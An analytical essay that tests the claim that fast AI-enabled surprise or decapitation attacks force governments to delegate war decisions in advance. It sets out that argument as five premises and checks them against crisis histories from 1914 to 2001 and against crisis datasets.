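# Do surprise attacks and threats to leaders shorten decisions to go to war?

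## The question and the argument to be tested

Governments have usually taken days, weeks or months to decide whether to go to war. Leaders consult advisers and allies, move troops, debate, and sometimes change their minds. Some people argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will let attackers strike so suddenly, and so precisely at a country's leaders or their communications, that the victim will have no time to deliberate. A government that wanted to be able to fight back would then have to decide beforehand, either by authorising subordinates to act without asking or by letting a machine begin the response.

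Crises can unfold at very different speeds. In October 1962, President John F. Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He and his advisers worked in secret for six days on how to respond before the crisis became public, according to the JFK Library's *Duck and Cover*. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Three strikes landed within a minute, killing the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and some 40 other senior figures, according to an Israeli military official cited in Military Times' *CIA tracked Iranian leaders for months ahead of attacks* (2026).

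The question is whether fast attacks force fast decisions. The six-day figure is how long a government took to decide, and the one-minute figure is how long an attack took to land.

### What counts as a decision for war

A decision to go to war is a political choice to begin, join or sharply widen an armed conflict. Presidents, prime ministers and cabinets make it, and it commits the whole country.

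Deciding to shoot down an incoming missile is different from deciding to go to war. The missile is already in the air, the crew has seconds or minutes, and a hit destroys one weapon without committing anyone to a war. Even people who want to slow down military machines tend to make an exception for this kind of defense. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), urges the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force, but it exempts time-critical defensive systems. Five seconds may be enough to check a target, but no cabinet could decide whether to go to war in that time.

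Defending a computer network also happens at machine speed, and mostly means blocking traffic or cutting off infected computers. It starts to resemble a decision for war when the defence hits back. In UVA Law's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, the legal scholar Ashley Deeks imagines a state whose cyber systems respond to certain attacks on its military installations by automatically setting off implants that do physical damage to the attacker. The attacker might well conclude that it was at war, even though nobody in the defending state's government had chosen war that day.

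Nuclear launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive, and it is probably what many people picture when they imagine a leader with minutes to decide. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, writes that launch on warning may leave leaders only minutes, while in other nuclear scenarios they may have days or weeks. Leaders have so little time under launch on warning because they fear that missiles still on the ground will not survive the attack, and most decisions to go to war do not depend on weapons at such risk.

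### Warning time, time taken and deadline

Warning time is the time between the first usable sign of an attack and the attack's arrival. Time taken is how long leaders take to choose a response after they learn of a threat. Each possible response has its own deadline, the moment after which that response is no longer possible or has lost most of its value.

Suppose radar picks up a missile at 12:00 and the missile will hit the capital at 12:10. The warning time is ten minutes. The deadlines are scattered much more widely (the figures are invented, to show the idea):

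| Possible response | Deadline | What sets the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the missile down | About 12:09 | The missile's flight |
| Get leaders into a shelter | About 12:05 | The missile's flight and the distance to the shelter |
| Fire weapons that the missile would destroy | Just before 12:10 | The weakness of those weapons' bases |
| Strike back with forces that survive | Days or weeks later | How long the forces, and someone with authority over them, hold out |
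| Call in allies, blockade, negotiate | Weeks or months later | Politics, and what the attacker does next |

If the first sign of the missile is the explosion, the government loses the responses in the top three rows, but the deadlines in the bottom two do not change. A surprise attack is one whose timing, place or method the victim did not expect, even if it expected hostility. Such an attack reduces warning time, but that alone does not shorten the time for deciding on a reply.

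For the reply to become urgent too, something else has to be true. The attack might threaten the forces that would carry out the reply. It might threaten everyone entitled to order one, or the lines along which the order would travel. Or the attacker might be gaining something by the hour, territory for instance, that would be much harder to take back later. The strike on Khamenei was about as fast as an attack can be, and it did not close off Iran's reply: Al-Monitor's *Iran leader Khamenei killed in massive US and Israeli attack* (2026) reported a new wave of retaliatory missiles the next day. (Whether anyone in Tehran decided on that wave afresh, or crews were following older orders, is a separate matter.)

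The time a leader takes to decide is also a poor guide to the deadline he faced. Kennedy at first favoured air strikes to destroy the Cuban sites before they became operational, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Handling of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. That deadline applied to the strikes but not to a bargain with Moscow. The State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* reports that by 26 October, when the sites were close to ready, Kennedy told his advisers that only an attack seemed likely to remove the missiles, but he insisted on giving diplomacy a little more time.

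### Decapitation, predelegation and automated response

Decapitation is an attack meant to kill, seize or cut off a state's leaders, or to disable their command system, which is the people, procedures and communications that carry orders from leaders to forces. The term also covers attacks on leaders below the head of state. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Edition* (2025) applied "decapitation campaign" to Israeli strikes on Iran's military leadership in June 2025. Israel was still holding back from killing Khamenei himself at that stage, Israeli defence officials said in the Albany Advertiser's *How the assault on Iran unfolded*. The term can mislead because it covers attacks with different effects. If a president is killed, there is usually a successor who can give orders as soon as people accept the succession, whereas a president whose communications are cut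 is still alive but cannot give orders to anyone.

Predelegation is leaders' advance authorization for subordinates to use force under stated conditions without a fresh order. The practice is decades old and needs no computer. In the interview with UVA Law, Deeks gives two examples: President Dwight Eisenhower gave seven military officials the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and more recent presidents have let the military launch offensive cyber operations without presidential approval. Under predelegation, a person still judges at the time whether the conditions hold, but that person is less senior. *(Sub)Delegating National Security Powers*, a longer article on such orders, warns that lower officials are generally less sensitive to the full range of foreign policy concerns.

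An automated response goes further: a machine begins the use of force when its conditions appear to hold, and no human decides at that moment. People do decide, but earlier, when they write the conditions and switch the system on. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons turns on the same feature. As the Federation of American Scientists reported, it defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets with no further human intervention. (The definition may not last. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from a Washington think tank.)

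The directive's category only partly overlaps with the category that matters for decisions to go to war. A missile-defence battery can select and engage targets by itself for years without starting a war. An automated cyber reply that wrecks a foreign power station might start one in a second, whether or not anyone considers it a weapon system.

### Two routes by which AI enters the decision

Most writing on military AI concerns how armies fight once a war has begun, such as which targets a system recommends or how much freedom a drone has. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, examine the earlier decision about whether to fight at all. The United Nations Charter governs that decision, while international humanitarian law governs the conduct of war. Erskine and Miller complain that efforts at international regulation have dealt almost entirely with conduct.

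They see two ways AI can enter the resort to force. One is automated self-defence, in which a system independently chooses and carries out an action that amounts to going to war. Their examples are unintended escalation between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles, and automated replies to cyber attacks. For a time, the machine has authority to devise and execute a response to signs of aggression, faster than any person could.

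The other route is the decision-support system, software that offers predictions or recommendations to the people who decide. It may displace some officials from the decision process, but humans still make the final decision. Erskine (2025) divides the work of some twenty researchers between the same two routes in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, a set of policy recommendations from an Australian government-funded project. In it, Deeks recommends that senior leaders give clear instructions on whether domestic law lets them delegate the use of force to autonomous systems, and by what standards.

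How soon this might happen is a matter of judgement. Erskine and Miller call their forecast speculative, but in the same article they call a more direct role for AI in these decisions imminent and inevitable. Their reasons are that AI already contributes indirectly, through intelligence work, and that no state wants to fall behind its rivals.

Automated self-defence means that no human has to decide at the moment of attack. Decision support still leaves that decision to people, and may speed it up or slow it down.

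### The argument in five premises

Sources tend to give only parts of the case for delegating authority in advance. Deeks gives the central part in the abstract that accompanies the UVA Law interview, where she writes that states may begin to see autonomy in initiating force as necessary against hypersonic attacks and other forms of "hyperwar", or war that moves too fast for people to direct. Her own advice to Congress is to legislate for strong oversight.

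A milder form of the same pressure already exists in Washington. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes one participant as saying that any discussion of the rules has to include what adversaries are doing. By contrast, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, as NOTUS described it, would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase the bill does not define.

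With the missing steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. Past decisions for war were slow because their deadlines were loose. More than five months passed between Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 and the start of the American-led air campaign in January 1991. On this premise the coalition took so long because waiting cost it little. The rival explanation is that going to war is slow work in itself, since leaders have to win over allies and legislatures and ship armies across oceans, and that a nearer deadline would not have hurried them much.

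2. Surprise or decapitation sets a deadline shorter than deliberation needs. This compares two lengths of time, and anyone who defends it has to put at least a rough figure on both: how long the victim has before its useful replies expire, and the least time in which a government can think the matter through. An attack that leaves two days is no great trouble for a cabinet that needs six hours.

3. AI makes such attacks practicable. States tried to kill enemy leaders and cut their communications long before AI, so the premise has to mean that AI brings off attacks that would otherwise fail, or that nobody would otherwise attempt. Finding leaders, following them and noticing when they gather in one place are the obvious candidates. In the case of Iran, Military Times reported, the CIA had tracked senior figures for months.

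4. Advance or automated authority meets that deadline better than the alternatives. The main alternative is survivability, the ability of leaders, forces or communications to keep working after an attack. A state can name successors, keep them apart and build spare communications, and so move the deadline back instead of racing to meet it. Decision-support software that helps people choose faster is another candidate. The premise also bundles predelegation with automated response, and one of them could pass where the other fails.

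5. The gain exceeds the added risk of mistaken war. Authority that stands ready can also go off by accident. A false trigger is an event that a person or machine wrongly takes to meet the conditions for a response: a radar fault, say, or a warship that has strayed off course. Against that risk stands the value of a reply that would otherwise never come, and perhaps of deterrence too, since an enemy who knows that killing the leaders will not prevent retaliation has less reason to try.

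The conclusion that governments should give subordinates or machines the authority to fight ahead of time depends on all five premises. Without premise 3, there is still an argument about surprise attack, but AI has no special place in it. A reader can also accept premises 1 to 3 and agree that the danger is real, but reject the remedy in premises 4 and 5.

Premise 1 makes premise 2 harder to satisfy. If leaders were slow only because they had time, they can presumably decide faster when they must, so an attack has to leave them very little time before deliberation becomes impossible. If deliberation is slow by nature, premise 2 is easier to satisfy, but premise 1 is false. The history of how governments have used their time therefore bears on both why past decisions were slow and how quickly a government can decide when it has to.

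## How long decisions for war have taken

If premise 1 is right, the same leaders should move faster when a deadline is near. Historians can follow three crises almost day by day, so they can check this and see how much of the time went to unavoidable work.

### Cuba, October 1962

An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October. The next day CIA analysts identified launchers and missile trailers in the pictures, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The CIA estimated that the missiles would be fully operational within two weeks, so an air strike had to come before the end of the month to hit them before they could fire. The hard information reached the president at 9 a.m. on Tuesday 16 October, according to his speech six days later (Kennedy, 1962, *Text of President Kennedy's address to the nation*).

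Kennedy's advisers leaned towards force from the start. *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, Naftali and Zelikow's edition of the White House recordings, says that when the morning meeting ended, the Pentagon team was due to study a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion. The State Department was to work out how to act promptly without surprising allies and losing their support. General Maxwell Taylor's *Memorandum for the record, October 16* records that one speaker was certain the United States should at least take out all the known missiles. A naval blockade came up only as a question. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, met at 4:30 that afternoon, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara joined them at 5:40, according to the JFK Library. By evening the White House had five courses of action to consider, according to the document list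 in the Office of the Historian's *October 1962*.

The preference for a strike weakened over the next few days. The CIA's director, John McCone (1962), proposed giving the Soviet foreign minister and Fidel Castro 24 hours to begin dismantling the missiles, with a massive surprise strike to follow if they did not. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, recalled in *Thirteen Days* (1969) that most of the group favoured a blockade by the night of Thursday 18 October. The Joint Chiefs still wanted an attack when they saw the president on Friday. He chose the blockade on Saturday, and called it a "quarantine" because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. On Sunday the general in charge of Tactical Air Command told him that even a heavy strike was not certain to destroy every missile.

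That warning mattered because a few surviving missiles could have hit American cities. Some advisers also disliked a strike's resemblance to Pearl Harbor, and others expected the Soviet Union to retaliate against West Berlin. A blockade also left Kennedy free to order a strike later.

Officials spent part of the week gathering information. A collection of documents from the CIA includes joint evaluations of the missile threat dated 19 and 20 October, another evaluation dated 21 October, and a 20 October estimate of the consequences of various American actions. Faster thinking on 16 October could not have supplied much of this information, because it depended on photographs that aircraft had not yet taken.

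Kennedy believed that the delay had improved the choice. In an interview that December, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, he doubted that his group would have chosen "as prudently as we finally did" if it had had to act within the first 24 hours. Several members of Congress had wanted a different response when he briefed them on Monday 22 October, just before his speech (Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright urged an invasion). Kennedy said in the same interview that he thought they would probably have come round to the blockade if they had spent five days on the alternatives, as he had.

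The records of 16 October support Kennedy's main point. On that first day, the discussion was mostly about how large an air strike to make. His own account is weaker evidence, because his gamble had just succeeded and the senators may simply have been more hawkish than his advisers.

The president's staff had also partly prepared his options before the six days began. *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, a chronology by Chang and Kornbluh (1998), cites a memo of April 1961 in which Robert Kennedy warned that the government had better decide at once what it would do to stop Soviet missile bases in Cuba. He listed three options: troops, a strict blockade, and a ban on arms shipments through the Organization of American States. In February 1962 the Joint Chiefs gave first priority to finishing their contingency plans for military action against Cuba, and in May the services rehearsed them.

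Kennedy announced the quarantine on the evening of 22 October, and American forces moved to DEFCON 3, a higher state of alert. Two days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called the blockade an act of aggression and said that his ships would proceed, according to the Office of the Historian's *Cuban Missile Crisis*. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed that if the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane, American aircraft would attack the battery that fired. On 27 October a battery shot down a U-2 and killed its pilot, but Kennedy put off the attack. That night his brother told the Soviet ambassador privately that American missiles in Turkey would also be removed. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal of his missiles on 28 October, twelve days after Kennedy's first briefing.

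Kennedy let the deadline for an air strike pass because he had come to prefer a response that did not depend on meeting it.

### The Gulf, August 1990 to January 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. President George H. W. Bush urgently had to deal with the risk that Iraqi troops might continue into Saudi Arabia, whose main oil fields were lightly defended and a short drive down the coast. His defense secretary flew to see King Fahd, who agreed on 6 August to accept American troops. The first of them set out the next day, five days after the invasion.

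Deciding to attack Iraq took much longer:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 August 1990 | Iraq invades Kuwait; the UN Security Council demands withdrawal |
| 6 August | The Security Council imposes sanctions; King Fahd accepts American troops |
| 7 August | The first American forces set out |
| 8 November | Bush announces a large reinforcement, to make an offensive possible |
| 29 November | The Security Council authorises force if Iraq has not left by 15 January |
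| 9 January 1991 | The American and Iraqi foreign ministers meet in Geneva and fail to agree |
| 12 January | Congress authorises force, by 52 to 47 in the Senate and 250 to 183 in the House |
| 17 January | The air war begins, 168 days after the invasion |

The contrast between 5 days and 168 is weaker evidence for premise 1 than it seems, because the second decision was harder to carry out. The same president with the same advisers did move quickly when he feared losing Saudi Arabia, and slowly once he had secured it. But paratroopers and fighter aircraft could fly to Saudi Arabia in a day or so to defend it, and Bush did not ask Congress first. Driving a large army out of Kuwait took heavy armoured divisions, which had to come by sea, and more urgency in the White House would not have sped up the shipping much. One corps came from bases in Germany, and much of its equipment was still arriving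 in January.

Bush expected allied and domestic support to fade if he waited. Paul (1995) opens *Time Pressure and War Initiation* with this case. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had argued for containing Iraq and wearing it down with economic and military pressure, which he thought might take a year or two. Powell reportedly told Bush that the force needed for this, about 230,000 troops, would be in place by 1 December. Bush replied that he did not think there was "time politically for that strategy."

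So the coalition had a deadline for attacking Iraq, though it was months away and its exact date was unknown. The Security Council then gave Iraq 47 days to leave, until 15 January. That deadline constrained Iraq more than the coalition, which could have waited longer.

It is also hard to say when Bush decided. The decision took about three months if he made up his mind when he approved the reinforcement at the end of October, and five and a half if he did so only when he signed the order to attack in mid-January. For part of the longer period, the government may have been preparing to carry out a decision that Bush had already more or less made.

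### July 1914

The First World War began with almost a month of deliberation followed by less than two weeks of ultimatums. A Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June. Austria-Hungary secured Germany's backing on 5 and 6 July, but did not send its demands to Serbia until 23 July, 25 days after the murder. It faced no external deadline in these weeks. The Hungarian prime minister opposed a war until mid-July, and many soldiers were on leave to bring in the harvest. The government in Vienna also deliberately waited for the French president to finish a state visit to Russia, so that the two allies could not easily agree on a joint response.

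After that, governments began setting deadlines for one another.

| Sent | From and to | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary to Serbia | 48 hours |
| 31 July | Germany to Russia | 12 hours |
| 31 July | Germany to France | 18 hours |
| 2 August | Germany to Belgium | 12 hours |
| 4 August | Britain to Germany | About 5 hours, to midnight in Berlin |

The senders set these time limits, usually to stop the other side from stalling. The speed of weapons did not determine any of them. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July even though its chief of staff did not expect to be ready to invade until about 12 August. The foreign minister wanted to declare war before anyone could arrange mediation.

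Mobilisation produced deadlines that were harder to dispute. Countries mobilised by calling up reservists and sending them to the frontier by rail, on timetables that staff officers had spent years preparing. Russia needed longer than Germany, and the German plan relied on this difference. Most of the German army would defeat France while Russia was still assembling its forces, which required capturing the Belgian fortress city of Liège in the first days. Once Russia started to mobilise, every day that Germany waited reduced its lead. Paul quotes Helmut von Moltke, the German chief of staff: "Every hour of delay makes the situation worse, since Russia gains advantage."

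Tsar Nicholas II was under similar pressure. He approved general mobilisation on 29 July but cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II, and ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary alone. His generals objected that this would disrupt any later general mobilisation. On 30 July he gave way and approved general mobilisation again, his second change of mind in about a day.

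How rigid the timetables were is disputed. On 1 August a misleading report from London suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war, and Wilhelm wanted to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke told him that it was impossible to improvise the deployment of an army that size. Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the general staff's railway section, argued in a 1925 book that the trains could have gone east. If he was right, Germany faced a deadline partly because it had prepared only one plan.

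Paul distinguishes the "immediate" time pressure at the height of a crisis from "intermediate" pressure, which can build for up to about three years while leaders watch an advantage slip away. German leaders faced this slower pressure too. They expected Russia to finish important railways by 1916 and to have increased its military power by 40 per cent by 1917. In December 1912, Moltke told a conference that war was inevitable and that sooner was better for Germany. Britain declared war 37 days after the assassination, but Moltke had been considering the question of war for at least a year and a half.

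Paul finds the same worry about losing the opportunity to attack in several other governments that started wars. Japanese leaders felt it for more than a year before attacking Russia in 1904. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, reportedly made his final decision for war in April 1973 and attacked that October. Most of Paul's cases come from wars that broke out, so they cannot show how often leaders felt the same pressure and stayed at peace. They do show that a government can take months to plan an attack even when it believes that waiting hurts its chances.

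For the final days of a crisis, Paul relies on the political scientist Ole Holsti, who compared 1914 with the Cuban missile crisis. Holsti found that time pressure weighed more heavily on decision makers as each crisis intensified. Under heavy stress, leaders tended to think about the immediate future at the expense of the distant one. He called time pressure probably the "most pernicious attribute" of a crisis. His warning is about the quality of hurried decisions, since the governments of 1914 did reach decisions in the hours they had.

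### What the crisis data measure

Three famous crises are a small and unrepresentative sample. The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, which scholars have maintained since the 1970s, offers a larger one. Version 16 of its data covers 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021, so it leaves out July 1914. Each government involved in a crisis has its own record, for a total of 1,131 "crisis actors".

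One variable seems to measure how long these decisions took. It gives the number of days between a government's perception of the trigger, the event that set off its crisis, and its major response. According to Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003) in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, the codebook for an earlier version, coders search diaries, memoirs and speeches for the day on which leaders perceived the trigger, and count that day as day 1. They then find the date on which the government formulated its most important response or, if that date is unknown, the date on which it carried the response out.

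In the Cuban missile crisis, day 1 is Kennedy's briefing on 16 October, and the codebook gives the quarantine as an example of a major response. Kennedy chose the quarantine on day 5, announced it on day 7 and put it into effect on day 9. The rule points to day 5, though a coder without good records of the private meetings might have to use day 9. In the Gulf crisis, the answer for the United States could be day 6, for the deployment, or day 169, for the air war, depending on which response the coder thinks most important.

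A major response also need not be a decision for war. The codebook's nine categories run from inaction and verbal protest through sanctions and mobilisation to violent military action. Its example of inaction is the Czechoslovak government's surrender in March 1939, when Germany was about to occupy the rest of the country. In the crisis of 1977–78, Cambodia's major response to Vietnam was to break off diplomatic relations. The day counts are publicly available, but a median of all of them would mix such cases with invasions. A median for the violent responses alone would be more useful.

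Even that figure would be little help in understanding the machine-speed wars people fear, in which attacks arrive in minutes, because the variable counts whole days. A government that replies within ten minutes and one that deliberates until late the same evening both score 1.

The project's definition of a crisis causes a subtler problem. The data include a government only if its top leaders perceive a threat to basic values, a high probability of military hostilities, and a finite time in which to respond. Older definitions required the time to be short. Paul explains that the project changed this to "finite" to allow for pressure from the size of leaders' aims as well as from the time available. Every case therefore involves some sense of a deadline, and the data contain no cases without one for comparison. None of the 80 variables in the 2003 codebook records when the deadline was, so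 a researcher can see that a government took twelve days but not whether it had two weeks or two years.

The starting point is also partly a matter of judgement. In *Introducing ICBe*, Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2022) turned the project's written accounts of crises into sequences of events, and concluded that the dates on which crises start and stop are arbitrary. They also collected 51 details about the Cuban crisis that recur across 2,020 documents, and found 17 of them in the project's account. Some of the missing details may be trivial, but a short narrative is weak evidence of how a government spent its time.

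Researchers have mostly used the data to study other questions. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) examined the trigger, the response and the challenger's reply in 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 to learn when these moves turn violent. They advise that crises are more likely to stay peaceful when a state's own moves are non-violent and the stakes are fairly low. They accept that stress and time constraints probably also affect leaders, but focus on the characteristics of states.

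Cowan (2007), in *An examination of international crises*, comes closer by testing whether stress on decision makers is associated with differences in several features of a crisis, including the time from trigger to response and the number of people who decide. He analyzed protracted conflicts, where the same enemies meet in crisis after crisis, separately from other crises. Stress mattered in both groups, but in different ways. That seems plausible, since a government facing an old enemy has probably thought about its reply before. But without a record of deadlines, we can't tell from a link between stress and speed whether leaders hurried because they had to or because they were frightened.

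### From time taken to time needed

Premise 2 needs a figure for the shortest time in which a government can think through a war. The political scientist John Oneal, whom Paul quotes, called time short when carrying out the preferred course takes nearly as long as the time available, or longer. By that test Washington needed months in the Gulf, because its preferred course required an army that was not there yet. But most of those months were needed to move the army, and a government with suitable forces already in place can skip that step. The figure for premise 2 should therefore cover only the time it takes to make the choice.

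The time a government took to decide is only an upper limit on the time it needed. Bush decided on his first deployment in five days, but he might have needed fewer. The fastest decision in these records was Castro's. In May 1962 a Soviet delegation proposed putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Castro consulted four colleagues and agreed the next day, according to Chang and Kornbluh. Nobody had given him a deadline. His answer was not a decision for war, but few peacetime decisions are as grave. The case fits poorly with the view that such choices are slow by nature, and also with premise 1, which implies that a leader with time to spare would use it.

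Premise 1 is about half right. Near deadlines sped up decisions in August 1990 and at the end of July 1914, so governments had been slow partly because nothing forced them to hurry. Much of the remaining time was spent moving ships, holding votes and gathering photographs.

A fast decision can still be a bad one, and the Cuban missile crisis is the most informative case here. The US government had a strong first preference, dropped it, and was later glad it had. The change took more than one day, and by Robert Kennedy's account most of the group advising the president had made it by the end of the third. President Kennedy chose on the fifth. A reasonable guess is that, for a novel problem with contingency plans already written, those people needed about two to five days to reach the choice they later stood by. This guess comes from one crisis, in which the president was alive, his advisers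 could meet every day, and the Soviet Union did not yet know that he had seen the missiles.

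## What surprise does to the time for deciding

Kennedy could spend five days choosing a response in 1962 partly because nobody had attacked the United States. The first half of Premise 2 holds that a surprise attack leaves the victim government less time than it needs to deliberate. Crisis researchers once included a similar idea in their definition of "crisis" but later removed it.

### Whether surprise and short time go together

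Hermann (1969), in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, defined a crisis by three features: a threat to a government's most important goals, a short time to respond before the situation changes, and surprise. He treated each feature as a separate scale, so a situation could have one without the others, and he expected governments to behave differently in each combination.

Margaret Hermann and Dayton (2009), in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, counted how often the combinations occurred in 77 cases where policymakers had seen a serious threat. The table shows their counts beside examples from Charles Hermann, who wrote the 1969 definition.

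| | Leaders had anticipated the threat | The threat surprised them |
|---|---|---|
| Short time | 7 cases (example: the Soviet blockade of Berlin, 1948) | 15 cases (example: the invasion of South Korea, 1950) |
| Extended time | 39 cases (example: the Soviet ultimatum over Berlin, 1961) | 16 cases (example: Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal, 1956) |

Leaders felt short of time in 15 of the 31 surprises, compared with 7 of the 46 threats they had anticipated. So surprise makes a shortage of time more likely, but leaders still had time to think in about half the surprises, including Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The exact proportions deserve little weight, because graduate students wrote the case studies and the cases include an oil spill and a chemical leak as well as wars.

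"Short" is also relative. Charles Hermann put both Korea and Cuba near the short end of his scale, although the decision on Korea took about five days and the one on Cuba about a week. He remarked that a missile attack already in flight would leave far less time.

The Suez case shows that governments can be taken by surprise and still take months to go to war. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, caught Britain and France unprepared when he nationalised the canal in July 1956. The two governments explored a conference of canal users and a United Nations resolution while they coordinated their forces, and they attacked Egypt three months later.

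The Berlin blockade, by contrast, was not a complete surprise. The Soviet Union had been restricting traffic to the city since January 1948, and by early April the American commander, General Lucius Clay, had proposed an airlift if the roads closed. When Soviet forces began to stop traffic on 24 June, he called for flights to start the next day. Hermann expected governments to decide faster in such cases than in true crises, because they would already have a plan.

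If he was right, surprise slows decisions. A surprised government has to work out what is happening and devise options it hasn't prepared, so it needs more time, and it also has less warning. Contingency planning reduces the time needed without giving anyone new authority to fight.

The International Crisis Behavior project, the source of the crisis data, dropped surprise from its definition of a crisis. Its co-founder Michael Brecher gave the reasons in a 1979 article, reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management* (2008). Soviet pressure on Berlin in 1961 did not surprise American leaders, nor did Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran in May 1967 surprise Israeli leaders, but both groups felt acute stress and changed how they made decisions. Brecher also pointed to Hermann's own early simulations of crises, which had found no significant relationship between surprise and decision time, though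 they had found one between threat and decision time. Hermann also dropped surprise from the definition he used in a 1980 article, according to *Crises in World Politics* (1982), by Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld.

Brecher's definition kept a finite time for response, and leaders can face such a deadline without being attacked. Iakhnis and James (2019), in *Near crises in world politics*, collected 86 cases in which leaders saw a threat and a deadline but no heightened risk of fighting. In one, Bulgaria decreed in 1950 that all Turks living there had to leave within three months, and Turkey had to prepare for the refugees.

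The simulations and the case counts differ on how closely surprise and short time are linked. Brecher's view lies between them. He holds that a crisis does not need surprise, but that surprise may make time pressure worse. Hermann and Dayton found some evidence of this in how leaders decided. They judged the process "path dependent", meaning that early choices constrained later ones, in 71 per cent of the surprises with little time and 33 per cent of those with more time.

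### What four victims decided, and when

A government under attack has to recognise that it is at war and decide whom to fight, by what means, and how far to go. It rarely makes these decisions at the same time.

| Attack | Decided within hours or a day or two | Decided or begun later |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | War with Japan | War with Germany, 11 December; first air raid on Japan, 18 April 1942 |
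| North Korea's invasion of the South, 25 June 1950 | American air and naval support | Ground troops, 30 June; permission to advance into North Korea, late September |
| Egypt and Syria's attack on Israel, 6 October 1973 | Large mobilisation; no first strike | Crossing the Suez Canal, 15–16 October |
| Al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States, 11 September 2001 | That the country was at war | First strikes on Afghanistan, 7 October |

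Congress declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, with one dissenting vote. No military deadline required this speed. The Japanese aircraft had left, much of the Pacific Fleet's battle line was out of action, and declaring war a week later would have made little difference to the fighting. Congress decided quickly because the question was easy. Everyone knew who had attacked, and the government had spent much of 1941 planning for a war with Japan.

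Deciding whether to fight Germany as well was harder, and President Franklin Roosevelt did not ask Congress to do so on 8 December. Three days later, Adolf Hitler settled the question by declaring war on the United States. But within hours of the attack, the navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, which meant sinking merchant ships without warning. Naval officers had been discussing that step for months.

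**Korea.** President Harry Truman first met his advisers on the evening of Sunday 25 June and committed ground troops early on Friday 30 June. Of the four cases, this one best supports premise 2, because the deadline was real. Hermann writes that as the South Korean army fell apart, American officials realised the invaders would take the whole peninsula unless the United States stepped in quickly. But the deadline came from the speed of the advancing army, and it still left Truman nearly five days. He used them to escalate in steps, trying aircraft and ships first and sending soldiers after General Douglas MacArthur had visited the front and reported that the South Koreans could not hold.

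Before dawn on 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders learned from a well-placed Egyptian source that Egypt and Syria would attack that day, around sunset. The attack came at about 2 p.m., so they had roughly ten hours. The chief of staff, David Elazar, asked for full mobilisation and an air strike on Syria. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, opposed the strike and wanted to call up fewer reservists. After hearing them both that morning, Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a large mobilisation but refused to strike first, because she expected to need American help and feared losing it if Israel looked like the aggressor.

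Ten hours gave the cabinet enough time to hear two sides of an argument and choose, but the army's plans assumed at least two days' notice to bring the reserves to the front. A few hundred soldiers held the forts along the Suez Canal when the Egyptians crossed. Faster deliberation would have given the army another hour or two, when it needed more than a day.

On the morning of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush told his vice-president that the country was at war. About an hour after the first plane hit, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American airspace, ordered every aircraft over the United States to land. Hermann and Dayton class the FAA's handling of the day as a surprise that left little time to decide. Deciding whom to attack in return took far longer.

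*Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* contrasts Pearl Harbor, an attack by a state, with the attacks of 11 September 2001 by al-Qaeda, a non-state group. After the 2001 attacks, American officials therefore had to decide whether to fight al-Qaeda alone, the Taliban government that sheltered it in Afghanistan, or other states too. Bush's advisers argued about Iraq at Camp David on the weekend after the attacks. On 20 September Bush demanded that the Taliban hand over al-Qaeda's leaders, and the bombing began 26 days after the attacks. The United States used part of those 26 days to secure access to bases and airspace near Afghanistan, a landlocked country that the Pentagon had no plan ready to invade.

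In all four cases, governments recognised within hours that they were at war, since an attack usually makes that plain. Choices that needed thought took longer, and in three of the cases the attackers had done little to hurry them. But all four victims kept their leaders and means of command, so these cases cannot show what happens when an attack is aimed at leaders.

### Warning that leaders do not act on

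There was some warning before each of these attacks. Ten days before Pearl Harbor, Washington sent its Pacific commanders what it called a "war warning". King Hussein of Jordan warned Meir in person in late September 1973. Israeli military intelligence saw the Egyptian and Syrian forces massing but believed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft able to strike deep into Israel.

In *Surprise Attack* (1982), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that victims of surprise attacks usually had warning but failed to respond in time. Analysts have to notice the signs, agree on what they mean and persuade their superiors. Leaders then have to believe the analysts and order a response, and the forces have to carry it out. Each stage takes time, and in Betts's view disbelief among political leaders often causes more delay than gaps in the intelligence.

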